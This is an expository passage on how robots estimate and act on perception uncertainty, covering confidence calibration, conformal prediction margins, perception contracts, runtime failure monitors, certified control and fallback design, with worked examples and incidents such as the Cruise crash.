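When a robot model outputs movements instead of labels, it is less obvious what its confidence refers to. Some vision-language-action models divide each part of a movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper, into discrete steps and choose among them with softmax. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the chosen steps and tested whether the average predicted success at the whole task. Calibration varied considerably across 22 combinations of four models and LIBERO's groups of simulated tasks. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on the tasks they did well, but UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern.

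OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. The model's probabilities concern the next movement, which can be obvious even when the task can no longer succeed. After an arm knocks over a bottle, the model may assign a high probability to a particular way of withdrawing the arm, even though the arm can no longer put the bottle on the rack.

Zollo and Zemel also tried a less resource-intensive alternative to an ensemble. They gave one model 20 rewordings of an instruction and averaged the resulting confidences, while the robot acted only on the original wording. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40 per cent. Averaging makes the confidence less dependent on a particular choice of words, but all 20 answers come from the same weights and share the same gaps in training. In another test, calibration error differed by up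 to a factor of two between parts of a movement, and correcting each part separately worked better than applying one correction to the average.

Zollo and Zemel ran all their experiments in simulation, mostly on familiar tasks, so they leave open how reliable these models' confidence would be under distribution shift. They also did not test models such as π0, which generate continuous movements and have no softmax probabilities to average.

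### Whether anyone can validate an uncertainty estimate

Sharma calls extracting uncertainty from a network contentious because "we do not know how to truly validate the 'uncertainty' thus obtained". A developer can compare a predicted distance with a measured one, but no instrument measures how uncertain the network should have been. If a detector reports a pedestrian with 80 per cent confidence and the pedestrian is real, that one result doesn't show whether 80 per cent was the right figure.

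Developers can test a model's confidence by checking many predictions together. If 80 per cent of the detections made with 80 per cent confidence are right, the confidence is accurate for that group. This result applies to robots that work in the same conditions as those in the labelled data, but it does not show that the confidence is right for each kind of input within the group.

Suppose a detector gives 90 per cent confidence to every object it reports. It is right 90 per cent of the time on clear days, which produce nine-tenths of its detections, but only 50 per cent of the time in fog. Its overall accuracy is 86 per cent, so a developer with representative labelled data would lower the confidence to 86 per cent. The expected calibration error (ECE) would then be zero, but the detector would still be overconfident by 36 points in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points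 out that weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data. A robot in fog therefore receives a long run of images on which its confidence is too high, even though that confidence is correct on average.

A developer who expects fog can collect labelled images of it and calibrate for it separately. The same approach works for night or a new city if the robot can detect which conditions it is in. Error margins from conformal prediction also depend on how closely the labelled data match the conditions of use.

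A network's confidence is hardest to check on inputs that nobody anticipated, where a warning would be most valuable. For example, measuring whether its confidence matches its accuracy on goats requires labelled images of goats. Developers who have those images can also train on them, after which goats are no longer unfamiliar. Developers can imitate the problem by removing a known kind of object, such as bicycles, from the training data and checking the network's confidence when it encounters one. Lower confidence shows that the method can respond to something new. But the test covers only objects the developers thought of, and the same network may still be 99 per cent confident that a goat is a pedestrian.

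## Error margins with a statistical guarantee

A planner can rely on a predictor's past errors instead of its confidence scores. If distance estimates have usually been wrong by less than 80 centimetres, the planner can treat every pedestrian as 80 centimetres nearer than estimated. Conformal prediction sets such a margin so that it covers the true value with a specified probability. It works with any predictor, even one whose confidence scores are meaningless, but it needs calibration data that resemble the conditions of use.

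### How conformal prediction sets a margin

Developers collect n calibration cases that played no part in training and for which they know the right answer. For a distance estimator, they compare each true distance y with the estimate ŷ and compute a score, which is the size of the error:

s = |y − ŷ|

They sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose α, the share of misses they will accept. The margin q is the score at position

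k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The robot then replaces each new estimate ŷ with the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

With 99 measured errors and 90 per cent coverage, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 metres, an estimate of 10 metres becomes an interval from 9.2 to 10.8 metres, and a cautious planner brakes as if the pedestrian were 9.2 metres away.

If nothing sets the new case apart from the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are sorted by size. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this condition. The guarantee does not depend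 on how the predictor works or how its errors are distributed, so it holds even for a poor predictor, though the margin will be wide.

High coverage requires many cases. With 99 cases, the margin for 99 per cent coverage is the largest of the 99 errors. Coverage of 99.9 per cent would require the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the method gives an infinite margin. A finite margin at that coverage requires at least 999 cases.

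### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is

P(ŷ − q ≤ y ≤ ŷ + q) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over both the random choice of calibration cases and new cases. A developer has only one calibration set, which may give coverage below that average. Across different sets of 99 independent cases, the coverage in use typically varies by about 3 percentage points around 90%.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each particular case. Like calibrated confidence, a margin can be right on average but fail often in fog. Similarly, if the calibration cases come from many warehouses, a robot that spends all year in one unusual warehouse may have low coverage every day. Marques and Berenson (2026) note in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* that no method can use a finite amount of data to guarantee useful coverage for every specific input.

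The guarantee applies to a single prediction, but a drive involves many. A robot that makes ten predictions a second makes 100 in ten seconds, and at 90 per cent coverage an average of about ten will have errors larger than the margin. If these misses were independent, the chance of having none would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Misses in successive images tend to cluster, so the real chance is probably higher. Setting α to 0.001 for each prediction would ensure at least a 90 per cent chance of no misses across all 100, but with 999 calibration cases the margin would equal the largest error among them. Developers can instead treat each drive as a single case and score it by its largest error.

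A margin around a reported distance also does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector misses. To cover missed detections, developers have to choose a score that includes them.

### Calibrating on whole rooms

*Perceive with Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this kind for a four-legged robot that crosses a room full of chairs. A ready-made network called 3DETR draws boxes around obstacles from depth-camera readings, and a planner finds a path between the boxes. Images from the robot's own walks would be poor calibration data, because enlarging the boxes changes the robot's routes and therefore the views its camera records.

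Mei and colleagues therefore calibrate on rooms instead of images. A room's score is the smallest distance q by which every side of every box must move outward so that, at every sampled position in the room, the boxes contain all the obstacles in view. If the network misses a chair entirely, the other boxes have to grow until they cover it, so the room gets a high score.

They computed this score for 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs, and allowed failures in 15 per cent of rooms. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, they chose a stricter position in the sorted list, so that the guarantee holds with 99 per cent probability over the choice of rooms. Their formula gives roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres, which turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle 2 metres wide.

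Because each score reflects the worst position in the room, the guarantee covers the whole walk on any route, as long as the planner uses the sampled positions. In at least 85 per cent of new rooms of the same kind, the enlarged boxes will contain every visible obstacle throughout the walk. The planner treats hidden floor as unknown, stays in space known to be free, and avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable.

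The large boxes also shrink as the robot moves. If every view's boxes contain the real obstacles, so does the area where the boxes from all the views overlap. For example, if one view places a chair between 2 and 4 metres along a wall and the next places it between 3 and 5, the chair must be between 3 and 4.

The robot hit nothing in 100 new simulated rooms, and it reached its goal in 90 of them. In seven rooms its map marked part of a chair as free space at some point, well within the 15 per cent limit. The paper reports 70 per cent fewer such misdetections than with the uncalibrated network. When the researchers instead enlarged each box according to the network's uncertainty, the robot reached its goal in 97 rooms but had misdetections in 67 and three collisions.

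The most informative baseline also used conformal prediction, but it averaged the errors over positions instead of taking the worst. Its margin was only 0.05 metres. It had misdetections in 54 per cent of rooms, and in 64 per cent after the researchers made the planner put more weight on the remaining distance to the goal. With the room-based margin, the figures were 0 and 2 per cent.

The researchers then tested both margins on a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, at an average speed of 0.4 metres per second. With the averaged margin, the robot had misdetections in every trial and hit a chair in 15. The room-based margin cut misdetections by 93.3 per cent, which implies they occurred in two of the 30 trials. The robot still hit a chair in three, so at least one collision happened without a recorded misdetection. The robot may have strayed from its planned path, which a perception margin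 can't prevent.

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot with the room-based margin collided in 3 of 15 trials and reached the goal in 8. The baseline collided in 10 and reached the goal in 5. The room-based margin's collision rate of 20 per cent is above the 15 per cent limit, but with so few trials the excess could easily be due to chance.

These are good results for a network that the researchers did not retrain, but the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the slower trials on the real robot. The calibration rooms were simulated and had one to five chairs, while the real rooms in those trials had four to eight. Using depth readings instead of colour images probably helped, because simulated depth is more realistic than simulated colour. The method also assumes that obstacles stay still. A failure limit of 15 per cent of rooms is acceptable in an experiment with chairs but far too high for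 a robot among people.

### Perception contracts

Developers can also work in the opposite direction, by calculating how much perception error the robot can tolerate and then checking whether the errors stay within that limit. A perception contract combines such a limit with a proof that the robot stays safe as long as its errors stay within it. The proof covers the closed loop, in which each estimate changes the robot's motion and therefore its next camera image.

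The approach goes back to Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They studied a simulated electric car that steers along a lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image, and further software works out the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. Hsieh and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and angles into between 40 and 160 cells. In each cell they fitted a linear formula to the perception system's typical bias, then used the steering rule and the equations of the car's motion to find a radius r such that any estimate z with

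‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r

keeps the car safe at the next step. Here z* is the true distance and angle, and A and b describe the bias. If every step is safe in this sense, the car never leaves the lane. The researchers also used a program-checking tool to confirm that the proof held for the controller's actual code.

The proof assumes that LaneNet's errors stay within the bound, which nobody can prove for a network of that size. Hsieh and colleagues therefore measured how often the errors stayed within it, using at least 300 simulated images per cell. With the finest division into cells, they did so more than 90 per cent of the time in several cells. Testing 300 images gives 90 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

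Near the lane centre the rate was close to zero, though the car was in no danger there. The proof required that the car's deviation never increase, which leaves an almost perfectly centred car practically no room for error. When the researchers required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit, the rate was no longer close to zero near the centre, but it stayed low in the positions that were actually unsafe.

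Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these rates as the probability that the car is safe. They sampled positions evenly, on three types of road in two kinds of light, whereas a real car drives in some conditions far more often than others. The rates are more useful for finding where perception is weakest and for deciding where the car should be allowed to drive.

Later work used inverse perception contracts, which take an estimate and return a region that should contain the real obstacle. The planner then avoids that region. Earlier versions used a single ellipse, which fits a chair well but also covers the empty corner of an L-shaped sofa. Du, Kim and Lyu (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, trained a network to output up to seven overlapping ellipses. The training loss penalises obstacle points outside the ellipses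 and free space inside them.

In simulation, a robot using these regions reached its goal without a collision in 88 per cent of 50 trials with a chair and a sofa, and in 90 per cent with two sofas. When it used one or two plain ellipses instead, it succeeded in 70 to 86 per cent of trials. In separate tests, the new regions contained more than 99 per cent of the obstacle points on average, so high coverage did not ensure a successful trip.

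The guarantee in this work is weaker than a proof of safety because it only bounds the average share of obstacle points outside the region, for independent trials with the same controller that produced the training data. The bound tightens as the number of trials grows, but Du and colleagues don't calculate its value for their network. A new planner could also bring the robot to views that the bound doesn't cover. Mei and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every sampled position.

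### When calibration data do not match deployment

If a robot is calibrated in daylight but works at night, the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Coverage can then fall by at most the total variation distance between the two conditions, the same limit that applies to test error. At a distance of 0.1, a 90 per cent margin still covers at least 80 per cent of cases.

Exchangeability can fail even when the calibration data come from the city and weather in which the robot will operate. If 99 calibration images all show the same pedestrian crossing the same road, the errors on them are a poor guide to the error on the next pedestrian. Developers need data from many separate encounters, chosen to represent those the robot will have.

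One reply is to let the margin adapt while the robot operates. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, adjust the working miss rate αₖ after every step k:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ)

Here α is the target miss rate, η sets the speed of adjustment, and eₖ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each miss lowers αₖ by 0.0095, which widens the margin, and each success raises αₖ by 0.0005. On balance, αₖ therefore stays level with one miss for every 19 successes.

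This rule does not require exchangeable data, but it controls only the average miss rate over time. If the interval covers every possible value whenever αₖ reaches zero, the share of misses after K steps exceeds α by at most (α₀ + η)/(Kη), where α₀ is the starting rate. With α₀ = 0.05 in the example, the share of misses is at most 5.6 per cent after 1,000 steps and 11 per cent after 100. The misses may also cluster, for example in the first seconds after a robot enters fog.

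The robot must also learn the true value soon after each prediction. This is easy when it predicts its own motion, because it can measure where it ended up. It is much harder when the detector misses a pedestrian, because the software may record a success. In the experiments by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, which concerned motion, random disturbances pushed simulated robots off course near an obstacle. Without margins, a wheeled robot failed in all 100 runs under each type of disturbance, and a drone succeeded in 40 to 45 per cent of its runs. With adaptive margins, both always succeeded. Separate upper and lower limits let them pass closer to the obstacle than a symmetric margin did.

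Marques and Berenson calibrate on places that look similar to the deployment site, so developers need no data from the site itself. Their simulated robot predicts its next position and velocity on ground that is slippery in places. The software compresses the camera's view of the ground, combines it with the robot's speed and commanded acceleration, and sorts the calibration cases into groups with similar errors, each with its own margin. A robot that has driven on ice can then use a wide margin on an icy road it has never visited.

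The target was to cover 90 per cent of cases. A single margin for all cases covered practically 100 per cent on normal ground but only 62 to 72 per cent on slippery ground, even though it was calibrated on data from the test map. On normal ground, its predicted regions had 40 to 53 times the necessary volume. Each region spans two dimensions of position and two of velocity, so it was about two and a half times as wide as necessary in each dimension. The grouped margins covered 90 to 94 per cent on both surfaces, although they were calibrated only on data from other maps, and their regions were at most 15 per cent too large.

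This is strong evidence that a single margin can be too wide on some surfaces and too narrow on others, and that grouping surfaces by appearance can correct this. However, Marques and Berenson calibrate motion predictions and assume the robot detects obstacles perfectly. Their guarantee covers one step at a time, and the calibration data must still include some ice. The method would put a slippery surface that looks like dry road in the wrong group.

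### The cost of caution

A margin that covers the whole room has perfect coverage but leaves the robot no space to move. In the trials by Mei and colleagues, the enlarged boxes left only about 0.4 metres free in some passages that were about 1.8 metres wide. A passage 1.4 metres wide would have been blocked until further views shrank the boxes. In at least four of the 15 fast trials, the robot neither hit anything nor reached its goal.

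The margin grew to 1.10 metres when the researchers turned the simulated chairs at random angles, because the boxes' sides stayed parallel to the walls and fitted the chairs badly. In one room the robot got stuck because the boxes left it no way through. The researchers then calibrated a different network, which predicts the occupied space directly instead of drawing boxes. The robot still had no collisions and reached its goal more often, by 46 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 40 per cent according to its results section. Du and colleagues found a similar problem with single ellipses, which forced their robot to detour around gaps it could have passed through.

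Withholding doubtful predictions can reduce errors, but it can also slow a system down. *Co-GLANCE* (Podolinsky, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone and a walking robot that inspect outdoor areas together. The system acts on a detection only if its confidence exceeds a threshold chosen to limit the error rate. For the rest, it uses conformal prediction to list the possible labels. In a test on 30 examples, this reduced the error rate for detecting people from 36 to 20 per cent, but the system withheld half the detections. It can send the walking robot to take a closer look at each withheld detection, which takes time.

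A more accurate predictor can have a narrower margin at the same coverage, but training it may use up data that developers need for calibration. Mei and colleagues split 400 rooms between training and calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached 94 per cent of its goals. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the robot reached 76 per cent of its goals.

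## Detecting doubtful predictions and acting on them

A robot can't rely on its error margins when it meets something its calibration data did not cover, so it needs a separate warning that its predictions are probably wrong. A runtime monitor gives this warning while the robot operates. The robot's response, such as slowing, stopping or changing planner, is called its fallback. Monitors miss errors and raise false alarms, and a badly chosen fallback can injure someone.

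### What monitors compare

A monitor doesn't have the correct answers while a robot is operating on the street, so it can't measure a predictor's error directly. It has to compare the prediction, or the input behind it, with something else. *Run-Time Performance Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys the methods engineers have tried.

Many monitors compare the current input with the training data, as the density models for street objects did. Others use the robot's past performance in the same place. One system in the survey used the robot's earlier visits to a location to estimate how well a pedestrian detector would work there, and allowed or refused autonomous operation based on that estimate.

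A robot can also check data from one sensor against data from another. Another system in the survey used lidar to find the edges of the road and compared them with the area that a network had labelled as road in camera images. If a robot has two cameras side by side, an object detected in the left image should appear at a predictable position in the right one. If it doesn't, the detector has made an error in one of the images, though the mismatch doesn't show which.

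Comparing predictions over time can also reveal errors. A pedestrian 12 metres ahead in one image can't have vanished a tenth of a second later, so a gap in her detections suggests that the detector missed her. A check of this kind could have flagged the car in Tempe, which changed its label for one woman several times in about four seconds. But it can't help if a detector misses someone in every image, because there are no detections to compare.

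Engineers can also train a second network on examples of the first one's successes and failures. One such network used a small drone's camera images to predict when the drone's navigation would fail. Other monitors store the activity patterns in a network's hidden layers during training and flag any input that produces an unfamiliar pattern. A monitor trained on past failures may miss a new kind of failure, because it is also a learned predictor and has the same trouble with distribution shift.

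### Detectors for robots that output movements

When a model outputs movements, a monitor has no labels or distances to compare. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which computes a score throughout a task and uses conformal prediction to set the band in which the score should stay. The method needs no examples of failure, which is practical because nobody can list every way a task might go wrong.

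In simulation, FAIL-Detect's best balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent across its scoring methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs a detector flags and the share of successful runs it leaves alone. Guessing gives 50 per cent. A detector at 76 per cent might catch 76 per cent of failures and also interrupt 24 per cent of successful runs. On average, the best detection times were shorter than a successful run, but an alarm near the end of a run can come after the arm has knocked something over.

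FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), also works without failure data. It looks for a series of unfamiliar observations combined with high uncertainty about the next action. The combination helps because unfamiliar surroundings are often harmless. For example, a new tablecloth changes the image, but the arm may still pick up the cup. In its developers' tests, FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. They tested it only on models trained for a single task. They expect it to work on large vision-language-action models but did not show this.

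*SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector for those larger models, using both successful and failed runs. The detector takes the internal features of a vision-language-action model as input and outputs one score for the likelihood of failure. *SAFE* found that these features differ between success and failure in similar ways across tasks, and therefore tested the detector on tasks it had not been trained on. In these tests, which used OpenVLA, π0 and a variant called π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots, the detector outperformed the methods it was compared with. Detecting failures on new tasks matters for general-purpose robots because developers can't collect failures for every instruction a user might give.

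*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) connects a detector to a fallback. A simulated robot arm handles vials and beakers in a chemistry laboratory. It follows the average of the movements predicted by an ensemble of up to 15 networks, each trained on a random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations.

The researchers recorded the variance of the proposals during successful runs and set a threshold for each of the seven components of a movement. Under the strictest setting, 90 per cent of the variances from successful runs fell below the threshold. A component counts as doubtful when at least eight readings in a window of nine or ten exceed its threshold; at 50 readings a second, the window lasts about a fifth of a second. If three or more components are doubtful, a slower, rule-based controller takes over.

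They chose eight readings by trying every count from one to ten and comparing F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. Eight readings gave scores between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the task. A single reading gave 0.67, the same score a detector would get by flagging every run if half the runs failed.

The table gives success rates over 300 simulated runs, with the strictest threshold in the last column.

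| Task (success, %) | One network | Ten networks | Ten networks with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 75.7 | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| Pick up and place | 67.7 | 69.0 | 96.3 |
| Insert a vial in a rack | 21.3 | 55.0 | 67.3 |

The backup greatly improved picking and placing. But the comparison doesn't include the backup alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from well-timed switching and how much from a good rule-based controller.

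Some failures never triggered the switch to the backup. For example, the networks could still agree with one another when a vial sat slightly wrong in the rack. At other times the system switched at a bad moment, and the backup tipped over the object it was meant to protect. On the insertion task, Jones and colleagues found that the backup did not reduce the rate of dropped or tipped vials, because a vial that had toppled out of the rack could not be recovered. The networks received each object's position as a number instead of estimating it from an image, so the simulated results don't cover errors in vision. The researchers also ran the system on a real arm but don't give a success rate.

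### Rare errors and false alarms

Tests of detectors contain many failures, whereas a robot fit for service should make few serious errors. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous error. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the bad frames and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. In a million frames,

bad frames flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

good frames flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

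share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is right, even though the monitor's balanced accuracy is 97 per cent, far better than FAIL-Detect's. At ten frames a second, the robot would get an alarm about every ten seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one good frame in 10,500.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in only about one case in a million. But a reflection that triggers the monitor in one frame is usually still there in the next, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting for two more frames also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 43 mph travels nearly 4 metres. Uber used the same remedy with a much longer delay, waiting one second before emergency braking.

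Missed hazards also persist from frame to frame. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder et al., 2026) describes a safety filter that infers its rules from camera images. If a vision-language model recognises a wet-floor sign, for example, the software marks the area around the sign as unsafe, then changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep the robot out of that area. The filter protects the robot only if perception finds the hazard before the robot reaches it.

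Suppose each image gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the sign. If detections were independent, the chance of missing it in all five images would be about one in 3,000. If whatever hides the sign in the first image also hides it in the other four, that chance is still close to one in five. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this by setting aside part of the permitted risk for the worst scenes and assuming deliberately low detection rates in the rest.

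A robot can also raise fewer needless alarms by ignoring errors that can't affect what it is doing. *Reliable Robotic Perception* (Antonante, 2024) proposes monitors that identify faults in a vehicle's perception and assess the risk those faults pose to the vehicle. With such a monitor, the vehicle would not need to respond if it misjudged the distance to a parked car it had already passed.

The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on the fallback. A false alarm every ten seconds would only delay a sidewalk robot that responds by slowing slightly, but it would endanger everyone behind a car that responds by braking hard on a motorway.

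### Checking evidence that an action is safe

In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues raise a further problem with monitors that do their own perceiving. They want a monitor to be simple enough for engineers to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, but they argue that conventional designs can't do all three. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple but may brake too late to avoid a crash. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system could brake in time without intervening needlessly, but would be far too complex to verify.

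Their alternative relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The main software, which may include neural networks, proposes an action and attaches a certificate containing evidence that the action is safe. A small checker blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose which readings to submit but can't forge them.

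For example, to drive straight ahead, the main software submits lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point is physical evidence that the line from the sensor to whatever reflected the pulse is clear. The checker confirms that the points span the lane and leave no gap wider than a set limit. In snow, the main software must identify and remove reflections from snowflakes. The checker needs no special handling for snow, because it only tests whether the remaining points are dense enough.

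Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The checker accepted certificates when the way was clear. The researchers also made the main software misidentify thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, as snow. The missing points left gaps, and the checker blocked the action. The checker had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared the certificates.

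The gap limit determines how wide an obstacle must be for the certificate to rule it out. One setting excluded obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, it excluded only those at least 90 centimetres wide, which is enough to rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A tighter limit needs more points and more checking time. The lidar can miss some obstacles altogether, such as a parking barrier that lies between two of its 16 horizontal scan lines. The checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it may stop the car for either.

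Certificates for lane markings are weaker, because paint on a road is a convention and a camera image doesn't directly show where a surface is. The main software submits an image and the lines it has found. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel, a plausible distance apart and visible in the image. In recorded drives, it caught several errors by openpilot, a driver-assistance program, but it also rejected lines that were faded or hidden by other cars.

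Bright reflections on a concrete barrier can resemble a lane line too, so the researchers added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the checker correctly rejected the certificate. But the checker relied on the main software's estimate of where the ground was, so part of the perception system again became a component that must not fail.

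A certificate that a lane is clear does not show that it will stay clear. In Tempe, checking only the car's lane would probably have let the car keep driving until it barely had room to stop. A better certificate would need evidence about where nearby people could move. Chow and colleagues also assume that engineers can give a logical argument that their design is safe, which is difficult when the design is a single network that turns images directly into motion.

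### Adding uncertainty to the cost of a route

Sharma's first method for managing risk raises no alarms. It makes doubtful ground more expensive, and the planner then trades that expense against distance. The intended use is disaster relief, where a drone photographs an area and ground vehicles carry supplies across it. A network labels every pixel of the aerial image, and the planner finds the cheapest route using

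cost(x) = C(label of x) + λ × Var(x)

C is the terrain's ordinary cost, which is 1 for drivable ground, 2 for trees and 3 for everything else. Var(x) is the dropout variance at pixel x. The planner's user chooses λ, which sets how much doubt matters.

Drivable ground with a variance of 0.05 costs 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5 per pixel when λ is 10, and 3.5 when λ is 50. To avoid 100 pixels of this doubtful ground, the planner will therefore take a detour of up to 150 pixels of well-identified road in the first case, and up to 350 in the second. At λ = 50, the doubtful ground costs even more than ground that the network confidently labels as impassable.

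Sharma used 480 simulated aerial images, taken from 200 metres up, to evaluate the method, about 300 of them for training. With λ = 10, the planner took a short route across the unfamiliar grass, and with λ = 50 it went around the grass.

A second step assigns vehicles to destinations. Several vehicles may head for the same place, and only the fastest counts. Sharma measures a route by its efficiency, the reciprocal of travel cost, and compares uncertain efficiencies by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For an uncertain efficiency f, this equals

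CVaR_α(f) = max over τ of { τ − E[max(τ − f, 0)] / α }

where E is the average over outcomes and τ is an auxiliary number that the software adjusts to find the maximum.

Suppose one route always has an efficiency of 5, while another has an efficiency of 8 nine times in ten and 1 the tenth time. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, so the second route scores higher, 7.3 to 5. With α = 0.1, CVaR averages only the worst tenth of outcomes, so the first route scores higher, 5 to 1. In Sharma's test with three vehicles and two destinations, one vehicle made the same kind of switch, taking a predictable route at α = 0.01 and a route with a better average but more variation at α = 1.

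To test whether a larger λ made routes more reliable, Sharma measured "surprise", the difference between a route's cost under the true labels and under the predicted ones. Surprise should fall as λ rises, but the results were mixed over six pairs of starts and destinations. Some routes planned with a larger λ stayed on drivable ground and had little surprise. Others were much longer because a few pixels with high variance had very high costs, and the extra length created more chances for error. Sharma concludes that users must choose λ carefully. The simulator's reference labels also treated grass as road, so surprise was a poor test of whether routes should avoid grass.

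If all the dropout runs agree on a wrong label, Var(x) is zero and even a huge λ adds nothing.

A planner can also reduce the influence of a doubtful prediction without adding a penalty. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a traffic light. The paper's planner keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, such as the light being red or green, and updates these probabilities with each image. It either discards predictions whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold or gives them less weight, so one blurred image does not override the evidence from earlier images. In the paper's tests, this made decisions more robust to corrupted images.

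### Switching between a classical and a learned planner

Repeated dropout runs are too slow for quick decisions, so Sharma's second method uses a simple rule to choose between two local planners, the programs that set a robot's speed and direction over the next few metres.

The classical planner, the dynamic window approach (DWA), considers the combinations of speed and turning rate the robot could reach next, simulates the arc each would produce, and picks the one with the best score. The learned planner, SACPlanner, is a network trained by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator. It takes a map of nearby obstacles and outputs a speed and turning rate. DWA drives smoothly along a clear route, while SACPlanner is slow and jerky but responds better to obstacles.

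Both planners run all the time. The software draws a line through the next eight points of the planned route and checks whether an obstacle blocks it. The robot follows SACPlanner if the last three readings all show a blockage, and DWA otherwise. Requiring three readings stops sensor noise from switching the robot rapidly between planners.

Sharma tested DWA, SACPlanner and the hybrid on a wheeled robot with lidar. Each completed ten runs in each of three situations.

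| Situation | DWA: collisions, time | SACPlanner: collisions, time | Hybrid: collisions, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turn through a narrow doorway | 50%, 21.8 s | 0%, 37.2 s | 0%, 21.1 s |
| Cardboard figure placed on the route | 100%, 30.7 s | 0%, 28.5 s | 0%, 23.6 s |
| Person walking towards the robot | 100%, 27.5 s | 0%, 33.1 s | 0%, 27.1 s |

In a further three runs each, a person crossed the robot's path. DWA collided again and the hybrid did not.

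DWA failed because it considers only one arc at a time. Getting round an obstacle takes about three arcs: one away from the route, one back towards it and one to straighten up. The first arc can look like a poor choice on its own, so DWA may turn back towards the obstacle. Searching all combinations of three arcs would take far more computation. SACPlanner doesn't search, because its training favoured first moves that tend to lead round an obstacle.

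The experiment made DWA look worse than it would in normal use. Robots usually recompute the whole route when something blocks it, but Sharma switched this off to compare the local planners alone. The lidar also could not detect obstacles at very short range, so once DWA had brought the robot too close, the obstacle disappeared from the map and the robot drove into it. The hybrid had no collisions in thirty runs, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10 per cent.

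The learned planner was the better fallback here, which is evidence against treating the classical method as the safe choice whenever a learned one is in doubt. The rule for switching planners worked because Sharma knew from earlier tests where each planner was weak. However, the rule responds to blocked routes, not to perception errors. If an obstacle is missing from the lidar map, the route looks clear and DWA, the classical planner, stays in control.

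### When a fallback causes harm

A fallback helps only if it starts early enough to work. In the Simplex architecture, which Chow and colleagues describe, engineers work out the set of states from which a simple, well-tested controller can always recover, and the software switches to that controller at the boundary of the set. The Boeing 777 uses a related arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. A car needs accurate perception to determine whether it is still inside its own boundary, because that depends on its distance from obstacles.

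Whether stopping is a safe fallback for a robot on the ground depends on the situation. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. A two-legged robot that cuts power to its motors falls over, and an arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over while she was pinned between the wheels. Pulling over to clear the lane often makes sense after a minor collision, but here it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

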